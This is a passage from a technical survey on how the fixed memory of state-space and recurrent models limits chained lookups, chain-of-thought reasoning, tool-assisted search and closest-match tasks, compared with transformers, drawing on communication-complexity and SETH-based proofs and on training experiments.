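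After $L$ rounds, the last player has the network's answer. All players send their messages at the same time, so a summary can't depend on anything sent in the same round. In the first round, player 2 doesn't know which row of the second table matters and has to send a summary that covers all of them. Player 2 then learns the right row from player 1's message, but player 3 doesn't learn which row of the third table matters until the second round. With short messages, the players advance by one table per round.

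To prove that these models can't do much better, Zubić and colleagues use *pointer chasing*, a standard problem about two people with limited communication. Alice and Bob have one table each. They look up row 1 in Alice's table, look up the result in Bob's, look up that result in Alice's, and so on for $K$ steps. If they take turns and Alice starts, each message is a single row number, which takes 12 bits for a table of 4,096 rows. With one message fewer, one of them has to describe many rows without knowing which one the other needs. In 2025, Mao and colleagues proved that Alice and Bob must then exchange at least on the order of $N/K + K$ bits for tables of $N$ rows.

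In the remaining step, Alice plays all the odd-numbered players and Bob all the even-numbered ones. Their $L$ rounds of simultaneous messages fit into $L+1$ alternating messages, each at most $K$ times as long as one summary. If a summary has $c$ bits, then $(L+1)Kc$ must be at least of order $N/K$. Since $c$ is of order $d^2p$, setting $K = L+3$ gives the theorem. The argument doesn't work for $L+1$ functions, because $L+1$ messages are enough to chase $L+1$ pointers. It doesn't work for $L+2$ either, because the last message would come from the wrong person. The theorem and the construction together leave open how much memory $L$ layers need for exactly $L$, $L+1$ or $L+2$ functions.

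The bound matters only for very long prompts. In a model with 24 layers, $L^3$ is 13,824. If the hidden constant is about one, the theorem requires at most one bit until each table has more than 13,824 rows. The prompt would contain 27 such tables, or about 373,000 tokens. By the construction, the same 24 layers could follow 23 tables of any size with one sufficiently precise number per layer. The theorem therefore does not explain why a deep state-space model might get a question about somebody's father wrong.

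### The order in which the tables arrive

Both the theorem and the construction assume that the starting key comes first and the tables follow in the order of use. If the text instead gives $f$, then $g$, and only then $x$, any of the $n$ keys could still be the starting key when the model finishes the tables, so the Index argument applies. The states of all layers together then need about $n \log n$ bits, or 49,152 bits for 4,096 rows, whereas three numbers were enough in the order assumed above.

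A model can avoid storing both tables. As it reads $g$, it could replace each entry $g(j)$ with $f(g(j))$ and keep only the merged table. If it repeats this for further tables, the memory it needs doesn't grow with the length of the chain, but it never falls below one full table. Extra layers help only by adding to the total state.

Order also matters for questions that branch like a tree, such as finding the US state whose highest mountain has the lowest elevation. A model has to work out many intermediate answers and combine them. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) shows that a recurrent network can do this with a state that grows only with the logarithm of the number of items, if the text presents them in a suitable order. Each sub-question has to directly follow its parts, as in the calculator notation 2 3 + 6 × for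 (2 + 3) × 6, and the branch that needs more memory has to come first. A balanced tree of 1,023 items then requires only nine stored results at a time.

If the text presents the items in a bad order, the state must grow in proportion to the number of items. This happens, for example, when the text lists the first member of every pair before the second member of any, because the model can't combine anything until halfway through. Yehudai and colleagues prove this for recurrent networks with any update rule and any number of layers. Their result is stronger than the $N/L^3$ bound, which depends on the restricted way in which state-space layers update their state.

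### How transformers take several steps per layer

Full attention copes well with the reverse order. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, show this with a task called *k-hop induction heads*, which repeats the lookup of an ordinary induction head $k$ times. Take the string

b a e b c a b e b d e a

The last letter is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". For the second hop, the model goes back from that "b" to the one before it, which is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". Each hop leads further back in the text, so the information for the first hop arrives last.

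The task looks as if it needs one layer per hop, but a transformer can do it in $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers. It does so by *pointer doubling*:

1. In the first layer, each position copies the letter before it.
2. In the second layer, each position finds the most recent earlier occurrence of its own letter and stores a pointer to the position just after it. This is one hop.
3. In the third layer, each position goes to the place it points to and copies the pointer stored there, which gives two hops.
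4. Each further layer does the same and doubles the distance again, to four hops, then eight.

If $k$ is not a power of two, each position also stores a second pointer that adds up the required jumps, so five hops become one hop plus four. A thousand hops need only 11 layers. Doubling works because every position computes its part of the chain in parallel and the KV cache keeps all the pointers available. Sanford and colleagues also show that transformers of limited width probably can't do much better than logarithmic depth, assuming a widely used conjecture about parallel computing.

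Transformers learn this solution in training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 500,000 to 5 million parameters on strings of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet, with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for up to 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, in line with the formula. The trained models' attention patterns also matched the intermediate pointers of the construction.

A fixed-state model cannot store a pointer for each position. Sanford and colleagues prove that a recurrent network, including Mamba, needs either at least $k$ layers or a state of order $N/k^6$ bits per layer, where $N$ is now the length of the whole text. The proof again uses pointer chasing with players who hold consecutive pieces of the text. The player with the last piece speaks last in each round but holds the first pointer, so the chain advances by one player per round.

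The same trade-off holds for *low-rank attention*, the family that includes Performer. Each player adds up the products of keys and values over their own piece of text and shares the resulting matrix, which lets every player compute the layer's output. If the model has fewer than $k$ layers, these matrices must together contain at least on the order of $N/k^6$ bits.

The sixth power makes the bound weak for long chains. With 100,000 tokens, $N/k^6$ is about 24 for four hops and less than 1 for seven. With the input in this order, the Index argument gives a much larger requirement for models that read from left to right. The last letter determines where the chain starts, so the states must hold an answer for each possible letter. When the alphabet is large, $k$ layers with tiny states can't do this. The theorem is more informative about low-rank attention that can look in both directions,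 because the Index argument doesn't cover it.

### When transformers also need a layer per step

Pointer doubling works only if each position's next hop can be found in advance, which some questions prevent. Suppose the text records where people lived in different years, and the question asks where Ines's father lived in 1850. The second lookup needs both the father and the year, and the year appears only in the question at the end. In a language model, later tokens can't affect how earlier ones are processed, so the line about Ines's father can't point to the right entry beforehand.

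Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, build a longer chain of this kind, in which every lookup after the first needs another piece of the question. The text starts with the last table and ends with the question. They prove that a transformer with $L$ layers can't perform $L$ such steps if $Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the length of the prompt. With $L+1$ layers, a transformer whose size grows only as a power of $\log n$ can do it. An encoder, a transformer whose tokens can also look ahead, needs only on the order of $\log L$ layers, because each table entry can attend to the question and double its pointers as before. Earlier proofs of limits on multi-layer transformers relied on unproved conjectures, but this one doesn't.

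This lower bound is even further from practice than the one for state-space models. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, $n^{2^{-8}}$ is about 1.06, so the theorem doesn't rule out any real network. It matters mainly because it shows that models with full attention still need depth. Yehudai and colleagues similarly conclude that, for their tree-shaped questions, a transformer needs one layer fewer than the number of levels in their construction, and that no fixed number of layers is enough for all trees if a standard conjecture about circuits holds.

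Transformers are better than state-space models at following chains, but the difference is one of degree. Both can follow $K$ lookups with about $K$ layers when the text is in a convenient order. A transformer can use only about $\log_2 K$ layers when the positions can prepare their hops in parallel. It also doesn't need a larger network when the table for the first lookup comes last in the text, because its growing KV cache holds all the rows.

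### Position lookups in trained models

None of the lower bounds shows how hard a chain of lookups is to learn. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a task it describes as a two-hop association. The model reads 200 tokens and then a query token that appeared among them, and has to output the position of that token. To do this, it has to find the token and then translate its place into one of 200 special position tokens. The second step is easier than a lookup in function composition, because the model can learn the link between places and position tokens during training instead of reading it from a second table in the text.

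All models had about 150 to 160 million parameters. Training stopped when a model reached 95 per cent accuracy or had seen 20 million examples.

| Model | Examples needed for 95% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Transformer with RoPE | about 7 million |
| Transformer without positional encoding | about 12 million |
| Mixed state-space and attention layers | about 12 million |
| Mamba or Mamba-2 alone | not reached in 20 million |

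Enlarging the state did not bring the pure state-space models to 95 per cent either. Lack of memory can't be the cause, because the 200 tokens carry only 3,000 bits even at 15 bits per token, and the Mamba model of similar size in the copying experiments had a state of about 12.6 million bits. In the same study, pure state-space models did learn a single lookup, returning the tokens that followed a given pair in a string of up to 100 tokens, but they needed about ten times as many examples as the mixed models. The position task also used strings twice as long, so the extra step may not account for all of the added difficulty.

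The models also learned in different ways. After about 2 million examples, the models with state-space layers had begun to improve, but only at some positions. A tenth of the way through training, Mamba-2 could already answer when the query token came from the beginning or end of the sequence, and it learned the middle positions gradually. The transformer made almost no progress until about 7 million examples, then learned all positions nearly at once. The mixed models succeeded early near the end of the sequence, then improved steeply at all positions.

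Pantazopoulos and colleagues then looked at the vectors the models had learned for the 200 position tokens. In the state-space models, these vectors formed a spiral, with neighbouring positions next to each other. The transformers developed no such order, even without positional encoding. The researchers suggest that Mamba's step-by-step update produces this structure and that it may slow down exact lookups, since similar vectors make neighbouring positions hard to tell apart. They didn't test this by changing the vectors, so the spiral could also be a side effect of whatever makes the task slow to learn.

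## Can writing out intermediate steps make up for a small memory?

A model can split a chain of lookups into single lookups by writing down each result. To find where Ines's father was born, it can first write "Ines's father is Marek", which gives the next lookup a name to search for. A transformer keeps these notes in its KV cache, where later tokens can attend to them. In a fixed-state model, each written token only updates the state, which stays the same size, so the model can't reread its notes or the prompt.

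Chain of thought therefore gives a fixed-state model more time to compute but no more memory. It also can't recover information missing from the state at the end of the prompt, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on the prompt only through that state. If the state no longer records where Marek was born, the model can only guess the town.

### What extra time makes possible

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that the extra time does help. Their small models keep a constant number of values, whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length $n$, so the state has on the order of $\log n$ bits. The proof uses an input that is almost all padding:

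1. The text has 1,048,576 tokens. All are zeros except the last 20, which encode a puzzle. (20 is the base-two logarithm of the length.)
2. The puzzle takes little memory to solve, only a few times 20 bits, but may take a number of steps that is exponential in 20.
3. Without chain of thought, the model has only the 20 updates at the end in which to work on the puzzle. If a standard conjecture holds, this is too little computation for some puzzles of this kind once they are long enough.
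4. With chain of thought, the model carries out one step of the solution per written token and keeps all its working in the state. A number of steps exponential in 20 is only polynomial in the length of the text.

The conjecture, PSPACE ⊄ P/poly, is that some problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory have no polynomial-size circuits, even if each input length can have its own circuit.

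### Retrieval tasks that stay out of reach

The same paper proves that chain of thought doesn't help with four retrieval tasks. They are Index (here, returning the token at a given position), associative recall, n-gram lookup, and counting, which asks whether a given token occurred more than a given number of times. A model whose memory grows more slowly than the length $n$ of the text fails at all four once $n$ is large enough, however much it writes before answering. Transformers of constant size can solve them all. The proof extends the Index argument by having Bob also run the chain of thought. He needs only the state to do this, so Alice's message doesn't get any longer.

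Counting how often a name occurs in a text also shows whether it occurs at all, so counting includes a lookup. Suppose a text names every employee who has signed a form. Asking whether a name occurs more than zero times is the same as asking whether that employee has signed, so the state must record whether each employee has signed.

### Deciding whether a graph is a tree

A task may need retrieval even if it isn't described as a retrieval task. One example is checking whether a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, is a tree, meaning that there is exactly one route between any two nodes. Wen and colleagues use a 1998 result on algorithms that read their input once to show that a model with a fixed-size state can't do this for large graphs.

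The proof turns a string of bits into a graph. For a string of four bits, the graph has nodes 1 to 4, one for each bit, and two hubs, nodes 5 and 6. If a node's bit is 0, an edge joins it to hub 5, and if the bit is 1, an edge joins it to hub 6. One more edge joins node $k$ to node $k+1$. With $k = 2$, two different strings give these graphs:

| Bit string | Edges to the hubs | Extra edge | Result |
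|---|---|---|---|
| 0101 | 1–5, 2–6, 3–5, 4–6 | 2–3 | A single path, 1–5–3–2–6–4, so a tree |
| 0110 | 1–5, 2–6, 3–6, 4–5 | 2–3 | A loop through 2, 6 and 3, with 1, 4 and 5 cut off, so not a tree |

Both graphs have six nodes and five edges, so counting edges doesn't tell them apart. The extra edge links the two hubs' groups and makes a tree if bits $k$ and $k+1$ differ, but closes a loop inside one group if they are equal.

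Alice knows the bits but not $k$. She runs the model over the edges to the hubs and sends Bob the state. Bob adds the edge 2–3, lets the model write a chain of thought of any length, and learns whether bits 2 and 3 differ. He can then restart from the same state with the edge 1–2, and again with 3–4. For a graph with $n$ nodes, he learns $n-3$ independent yes-or-no answers this way, so the state must hold at least $n-3$ bits.

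A transformer of constant size can solve the task by writing out a tour of the graph. Starting from node 1, it follows an unused edge if there is one and otherwise steps back to the node it came from. For 0101, the tour is 1, 5, 3, 2, 6, 4, 6, 2, 3, 5, 1. The tour of a connected graph with $n$ nodes has $2n-1$ entries, so this tour of 11 entries has reached all six nodes. The graph has five edges, so it is a tree. For 0110, the tour is 1, 5, 4, 5, 1, which reaches only three nodes. At each step the transformer looks up the next edge in the prompt or the earlier node in its own tour. A fixed-state model has to do both kinds of lookup from its state.

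This limit is far too loose to constrain real models. The 340-million-parameter language models described earlier have about 42 million bits of state, so the theorem rules out only graphs with more than about 42 million nodes.

### Trained models on trees and on Wikipedia questions

Wen and colleagues trained Mamba models and transformers with 0.5, 1 and 2 million parameters on graphs of this kind with 16, 32 and 64 nodes. They tested each model on 5,000 graphs. Neither architecture learned to answer directly. Training on written tours helped both, but Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the graphs grew, and the transformers did better throughout.

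The researchers describe this as consistent with their theory, but the memory bound can't be the direct cause. A graph with 64 nodes has 63 edges, and a plain list of them takes 756 bits, which fit in 48 numbers of 16 bits each. Even a small Mamba has a larger state than that. The result looks more like the recall failures in earlier sections, where models stored far less than their state could hold.

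The second experiment used HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Wen and colleagues compared Phi-1.5, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, with a Mamba model of similar size *distilled* from it (trained to imitate its outputs). They kept 350 questions that all their models answered correctly when given only the two relevant paragraphs, then added irrelevant paragraphs to bring the total to eight. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

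When the paragraphs came in random order, both models' accuracy fell, and Mamba's fell more. When the two relevant paragraphs came last, accuracy stayed stable however many others came before them, so longer text alone was not the problem. But placing the relevant paragraphs last also puts them closer to the question, so the test doesn't show whether Mamba had trouble finding them or remembered distant text less well.

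### Letting the model search its own text

A tool that searches the text can return what the state has lost. Whether it does so reliably depends on which searches the tool accepts. Wen and colleagues first consider a tool for associative recall, which takes a token and returns the one that followed it. They prove that a model with a state of order $\log n$ bits still can't solve Index with this tool. The counterexample is a text in which every second token is a star:

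K * M * P * R *

Suppose the model must find the fifth token, P. If it looks up what followed K, M or R, the tool always returns a star. If it looks up what followed a star, the tool returns M, from the first match. The model could have predicted all of these results after reading three tokens, so the tool gives it no new information about the rest of the text.

Regular expressions, the search patterns used in many text editors and programming tools, solve the problem because they can also search by position. For Index, the model writes a pattern that means "skip four tokens and return the next one". Other patterns handle the remaining tasks. One, for example, matches only if a name appears at least three times. The tool runs the pattern over everything written so far and adds the result to the text, where the model reads it as a new token.

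With this tool, a very simple recurrent network with a state of order $\log n$ bits can solve all four retrieval tasks in a constant number of steps, and can check trees as well. It can also carry out any polynomial-time computation by simulating a *Turing machine*, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The state holds the machine's current instruction and its position on the tape, and the written text serves as memory for the tape's contents. Whenever a cell changes, the network writes a note such as "cell 7 is now 1", and to read the cell it searches for the latest note about it.

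Storing text for a search tool takes much less space than keeping a KV cache. At about 15 bits per token, 100,000 tokens take less than 200 kilobytes, compared with 8.2 gigabytes for the cache in the earlier example. The time saving is less certain, because checking a tree takes at least about one search per node and each search may scan the whole text. Total scanning time can therefore still grow with the square of the text's length unless the tool keeps an index.

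In the tree experiment, every model became nearly perfect when trained to write search queries. The models had to write only the nodes and markers in each query, not the full pattern. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that no training data exist for this kind of search, so their result shows what the models lack but doesn't provide a ready method.

Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, ask the same question about tools in general. They prove that a tool with a finite number of internal states adds almost nothing to what a model can compute, provided the tool's commands and replies also come from finite lists. The model can simulate such a tool by tracking the tool's state along with its own. For a tool with 1,024 states, for example, it needs 10 extra bits of memory plus a small constant.

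A model with a small fixed memory can run any program if it has a tool that can read a cell of an unlimited tape, write to it, and move one cell left or right. Without a tool, checking whether two strings of $n$ bits are equal takes at least $2^n$ states, but with the tape one model of fixed size can do it for every $n$. The tape starts with the whole input written on it, so the model can reread the input as well as take notes. The proof puts no limit on the number of tool calls, and it doesn't show that training would find such a model.

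### Writing while reading

Models usually write their chain of thought after the prompt, and Zubić and colleagues show that this timing matters for multi-layer state-space models. Steps written after the prompt leave the paper's lower bound for function composition unchanged. In the proof, the last player has the final state of every layer once the prompt ends, so it can generate the remaining text without further messages from the other players. Zubić and colleagues add that such steps may still help on other tasks.

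Suppose the model can write a token of its own after reading each input token. It can put the contents of its state into that token, which then becomes its next input, so a layer's update can now depend on what the state holds.

In the earlier example, the starting key was 3, $g$ mapped 3 to 8, and $f$ mapped 8 to 5. One layer can follow this chain:

1. The state holds the key, 3.
2. When row 3 of $g$ arrives, the layer leaves its state alone and writes a token that contains the row number, the value 8 and the key 3.
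3. The layer reads this token. The row number and the key match, so it stores 8 as the next key. At other rows they don't match, and it stores nothing new.
4. At the end of $g$, the next key replaces the old one, and the layer looks for row 8 as it reads $f$.

The layer only has to store the current key, the next key, the row number and a working copy of the key. For tables with 4,096 rows, that takes about 50 bits, however many tables there are. Without the extra tokens, the construction needed one more layer than there were tables.

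Zubić and colleagues prove that a model that writes intermediate steps while reading is about as powerful as any deterministic algorithm that reads its input once and has the same number of bits of memory. The Index bound applies to those algorithms too, so pausing to write doesn't help if the starting key comes after the tables.

The method doubles the number of updates. The model must also write each token before it can read the next part of the prompt, so it may lose much of the speed of processing many tokens at once. The written tokens in the proof are vectors with exact values instead of words. Zubić and colleagues leave open whether fewer than one written token per input token would be enough.

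### When each step depends on earlier ones

In many tasks the chain of thought itself becomes the long text from which the model has to retrieve. Ren, Li and Liu (2025), in *Exploring the Limitations of Mamba in COPY and CoT Reasoning*, study this with *dynamic programming*, a method that solves a problem by filling in a list of partial answers, each based on earlier ones. One example is finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers, where the chosen numbers must stay in order but needn't be adjacent:

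| Number | 13 | 32 | 12 | 39 | 84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest increasing subsequence ending here | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

To get the 4 under 84, the model looks at the earlier numbers smaller than 84, takes the largest value recorded for any of them, which is 3, and adds one. The number it needs may be anywhere in the list.

Ren and colleagues construct Mamba layers that can write correct chains of up to $T$ tokens for any such problem, but the layers' size grows in proportion to $T$, so the total work grows with $T^2$, as it does for a transformer. If each step depends only on the last $m$ results, layers of size proportional to $m$ are enough, and total work grows with $mT$. For a chain of 10,000 tokens in which each step needs the last 100, this reduces the work a hundredfold. These constructions don't rule out a smaller Mamba that also solves the general case.

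Their analysis also shows that forgetting makes earlier steps harder to retrieve. They give conditions that guarantee a layer returns the right earlier value. For full attention, the matching score has to exceed the others by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the distance to that value. For Mamba, whose stored values decay at every token, the required score grows exponentially with the distance.

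Ren and colleagues tested Mamba and a transformer of similar size on increasing subsequences, with lists of 30 and 70 numbers. Mamba did better when both models answered directly. With chain of thought, the transformer did better, and Mamba did worse than when it answered directly. Ren and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's fixed capacity. But 70 two-digit numbers carry fewer than 500 bits, so it seems more likely that Mamba had trouble learning to store and retrieve the steps than that its state was full.

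### More rounds of thought with the same memory

*Looped transformers* do extra computation by running the same layers repeatedly instead of writing tokens. From one round to the next, they can carry a vector for every input position or only a few vectors, called slots. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* analyses the version with few slots. Unlike a fixed-state model, this version can reread the whole input in every round, so studying it separates the effect of having little working memory from the effect of losing the input.

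With $s$ slots of $d$ numbers and $p$ bits per number, a computer can simulate $T$ rounds using memory of order

$$s\,d\,p + \log n + \log T.$$

The simulation stores only the slots and a round counter and recomputes everything else from the input, so more rounds add time but hardly any memory. If the slots hold only a number of bits polynomial in $\log n$, the model can't solve the hardest problems in P (the class of problems solvable in polynomial time), even with polynomially many rounds. This assumes the standard conjecture that some problems in P need more memory than that. A transformer that writes a chain of thought of polynomial length can solve these hardest problems because it can reread the steps it has written.

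In a small experiment, looped models had to follow several independent chains of pointers among 16 cells at once. When a model had fewer slots than chains, its accuracy averaged 4 per cent. A version that carried a vector for every cell scored 99.9 per cent on two, four and eight chains. Each slot could hold far more than the four bits needed to record one cell, so the failure reflects how the trained models used their slots and doesn't prove a limit on what they could hold. Even with 16 slots for eight chains, some training runs nearly failed, while others were nearly perfect.

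### Models trained for long reasoning

Most mathematical problems are short, and a step often depends mainly on recent ones, so the memory bounds still allow a fixed-state model to reason well. To test this, Paliotta, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Slow, Fast*, distilled Llama transformers with 1 and 3 billion parameters into pure Mamba models and into hybrids with a few attention layers. They had each model write many solutions to each problem and measured how often at least one was correct.

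For a given number of attempts, the distilled models found a correct solution less often than the transformers. But they wrote faster, especially when producing many solutions at once, so they did better under most fixed time budgets. The chains of thought were fairly short. The pure Mamba models trained on contexts of 2,048 tokens, and the speed tests had each model write 512.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *M1*, went on to much longer reasoning. They distilled a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into a hybrid, trained it on 8 billion tokens of worked reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, on chains of up to 32,000 tokens. They compared it with a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model:

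| Mathematics benchmark, accuracy in % | M1, 3 billion parameters | Transformer, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.0 | 28.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.6 | 43.3 |

M1 was close on three of the four, but it had twice as many parameters as the transformer it was compared with. It generated text more than three times as fast as a transformer of its own size. As context for the lower scores, Wang and colleagues note that M1's base model was trained on much less mathematics than the smaller transformer's. But 6 of M1's 28 layers use full attention and have access to the whole chain, so the result doesn't show how well a pure fixed-state model would handle 32,000 tokens of its own reasoning.

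*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) offers indirect evidence that long reasoning may need little memory. In this paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter transformer is trained to reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, the system clears the context and restarts the model with the prompt and a short piece of text carried over from that chunk. Through reinforcement learning, the model learns to write the information it will need into that text. Reasoning this way for up to 24,000 tokens, it matched or beat a model trained to reason in one continuous chain of the same length. The model still has full attention within each chunk and sees the original question at every restart, so the short text has to preserve only its progress.

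## Why is finding the closest match hard for every sub-quadratic model?

The lookups discussed so far require an exact match, such as a name that appears in both the question and the text. Many practical tasks require the closest match instead. A support team may want the old ticket that most resembles a new one, and conference organisers may want the two most similar papers among 1,000 submissions.

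These requests are hard for different reasons. Matching the new ticket takes one comparison with each old ticket, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of old tickets. But a model that reads the old tickets first must remember them until the new one arrives. Among the 1,000 submissions, any of 499,500 pairs could be the answer, and in the worst case no known method is much faster than checking them all, so running time is an obstacle even for a model that remembers everything.

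### The stored item nearest to one query

Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues study the one-query problem in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024). The model reads a list of vectors, each followed by a label of 0 or 1, and then a new vector, the query. It has to output the label of the listed vector nearest to the query. All vectors have length one, so the nearest one has the largest dot product with the query. Associative recall is the special case in which the query equals a listed vector.

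That special case is enough to prove, by the Index argument, that a recurrent model's state needs at least one bit per stored vector, whatever the update rule. The bound is again loose for large models. A state of 128 64-bit numbers reaches the limit at 8,192 vectors, while the 42-million-bit state of the language models described earlier reaches it at 42 million.

A two-layer transformer can do the task with a width and precision that grow only with the logarithm of the text's length:

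1. Every position has an *address*, a vector nearly perpendicular to all other addresses. The token for a stored vector carries its own address and that of the label after it.
2. At the query, the first layer compares the new vector with all the others. Without a correction, the query would match itself best. A label token, which contains no vector, would score 0 and could beat a nearest neighbour whose dot product is negative. The construction therefore adds 3 to the score of every vector, gives labels about −6, and subtracts 10 at the query's own address. Stored vectors then score between 2 and 4, and everything else about −6.
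3. The layer multiplies the scores by a large factor, so that at least nine tenths of the softmax weight falls on the nearest vector, and returns the address of its label. The other tenth of the weight blurs this address. But each entry is +2 or −2 before blurring and keeps a size of at least 1.6 with the right sign, so the network can restore it exactly.
4. The second layer looks up that address and returns the label.

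The factor in step 3 depends on the gap between the nearest vector's dot product and the runner-up's. If the gap is 0.01 and the text has 2,000 tokens, the factor has to be roughly 1,000. Bhattamishra and colleagues assume that the gap shrinks no faster than some fixed inverse power of the text's length.

### The closest pair among many documents

For the problem with no query, Alman and Yu represent each document by a list of $\ell$ ones and zeros, which record whether it contains each of $\ell$ chosen keywords. With the keywords "apple", "tree", "computer" and "ten", the sentence "There are ten apples on the apple tree" becomes (1, 1, 0, 1). They measure how alike two documents are by *cosine similarity*:

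$$\text{similarity}(v,w) = \frac{\langle v,w\rangle}{\|v\|\,\|w\|} = \frac{\text{number of shared keywords}}{\sqrt{(\text{keywords in } v)\times(\text{keywords in } w)}} .$$

Dividing by the square root of the product of the two keyword counts keeps long documents from looking similar to everything. A document with 16 keywords may contain all four keywords of a short one, but their similarity is only $4/\sqrt{16 \times 4} = 0.5$, while two documents with exactly the same four keywords have similarity 1.

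The task is to find the most or least similar pair among $n$ documents. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 documents and about 500 billion for a million. A model whose computation grows linearly with text length does 1,000 times as much work on the larger collection, which has about a million times as many pairs.

An algorithm is *truly sub-quadratic* if it runs in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. For example, $n^{1.9}$ qualifies but $n^2/\log n$ does not. Alman and Yu's theorems are about truly sub-quadratic algorithms, which include nearly all practical sub-quadratic models.

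### From a logic puzzle to four documents

Alman and Yu's proof is a *reduction*, showing that a fast method for the document problem would also give a fast method for *Orthogonal Vectors*, a well-studied problem that nobody has solved quickly. The problem is to decide whether, among $n$ lists of ones and zeros, any two never have a 1 in the same place. For documents, this means deciding whether any two have no keyword in common.

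Until October 2026, the main reason to think this problem hard was its link to a logic puzzle called $k$-SAT. The puzzle has $N$ yes-or-no variables and a set of rules, each of which mentions at most $k$ variables. The task is to decide whether some choice of answers satisfies every rule. Trying all choices takes about $2^N$ steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) was the conjecture that no method cuts this exponent by a fixed fraction for all $k$, so that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $k$ for which $k$-SAT takes at least about $2^{(1-\varepsilon)N}$ steps.

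Ryan Williams connected the two problems in 2005. Guangyan Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, sets out the construction, known as *split and list*. Suppose Ann and Ben may each come to dinner, and there are three rules:

- Rule 1: Ann comes or Ben comes.
- Rule 2: Ann stays away or Ben comes.
- Rule 3: Ann stays away or Ben stays away.

The construction turns this puzzle into four documents:

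1. Split the variables into two halves, here Ann's choice and Ben's choice.
2. Write one document for each possible choice in each half. Its keywords are the rules that this choice fails to satisfy by itself.
3. Add the keyword "Ann" to all of Ann's documents and "Ben" to all of Ben's, so that two documents from the same half always share a keyword.
4. Look for two documents with no keyword in common.

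| Document | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | "Ann" | "Ben" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann stays away | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann comes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben stays away | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben comes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only "Ann stays away" and "Ben comes" have no open rules in common, so together they satisfy every rule. Their similarity is 0, while the other five pairs have similarities of 0.33 or 0.41. A program that finds the least similar pair of documents therefore solves the puzzle.

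With $N$ variables, each half can be assigned in $2^{N/2}$ ways. Forty variables give about 2.1 million documents, and pairing one document from each half covers all $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible answers. An algorithm that handled $n$ documents in time $n^{1.9}$ would solve the puzzle in about $2^{0.95N}$ steps, which would contradict SETH for large enough $k$.

The proof takes more work for the *most* similar pair. Alman and Yu flip the ones and zeros of the second document in a pair. "Ben comes" is (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which flips to (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). "Ann stays away" shares both its keywords with the flipped version, so it shares none with the original. In general, two documents share no keywords exactly when the flipped version of the second contains every keyword of the first.

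This method works if the originals and the flipped documents form two separate lists and the answer must take one from each. In a single list, the most similar pair might be two originals, which doesn't help solve the puzzle. Adding a different keyword to each half makes this worse, because it raises the similarity within each half. For a single list, Alman and Yu adapt a more elaborate construction from Karthik and Manurangsi (2020), which needs much longer vectors.

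### The theorems

For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $c$ for which no algorithm solves the following problems in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$, if SETH or the conjecture about Orthogonal Vectors holds:

| Problem | Vector length $\ell$ | Approximation factors covered |
|---|---|---|
| Least similar pair, in one list or across two | $c \log n$ | any factor |
| Most similar pair across two lists | $c \log n$ | exact answer only |
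| Most similar pair in one list | $n^{c/\log\log n}$ | up to $\left(1+\frac{1}{\log\log n}\right)^{\log n/(\log\log n)^2}$ |

An approximate answer to the first problem may have a similarity up to $\gamma$ times the smallest one. If two documents have nothing in common, their similarity is 0, and $\gamma$ times 0 is still 0, so the algorithm must find such a pair however large $\gamma$ is.

The length $c \log n$ is short. A million documents need about $20c$ keywords, using logarithms to base two. With fewer than $\log n$ keywords, some documents would have to be identical. The length in the last row eventually exceeds every power of $\log n$ but stays below every power of $n$. The approximation factor in that row also grows without limit, but slowly at first. For a million documents, the formula gives about 1.25.

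Alman and Yu prove similar bounds for the *threshold* versions, where the task is only to decide whether some pair has similarity of at least, or at most, a given $t$. Vectors of length $\ell$ can have only about $\ell^3$ different similarities, so a fast method for every threshold could find the exact maximum or minimum by repeatedly halving the range.

### How one attention head finds the pair

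A transformer spends quadratic time, but this alone doesn't guarantee that it can solve a quadratic-time problem. Alman and Yu mention a task called Match3, which a textbook algorithm solves in quadratic time but a one-layer transformer cannot solve unless it is very wide or has many heads. They therefore construct a one-layer transformer with a single attention head for document similarity. The version for Orthogonal Vectors works as follows:

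1. Each document is one token. An additional reference token contains only zeros.
2. The score between two tokens is $-3\ln n$ times the number of keywords they share. After the exponential, a document that shares $s$ keywords has weight $n^{-3s}$. This is 1 if the documents share nothing and at most $1/n^3$ otherwise. The reference token always has weight 1.
3. The value of each token is its number of keywords, so the reference token's value is 0.
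4. A small network after the attention head reports a pair if the output at any token is large enough.

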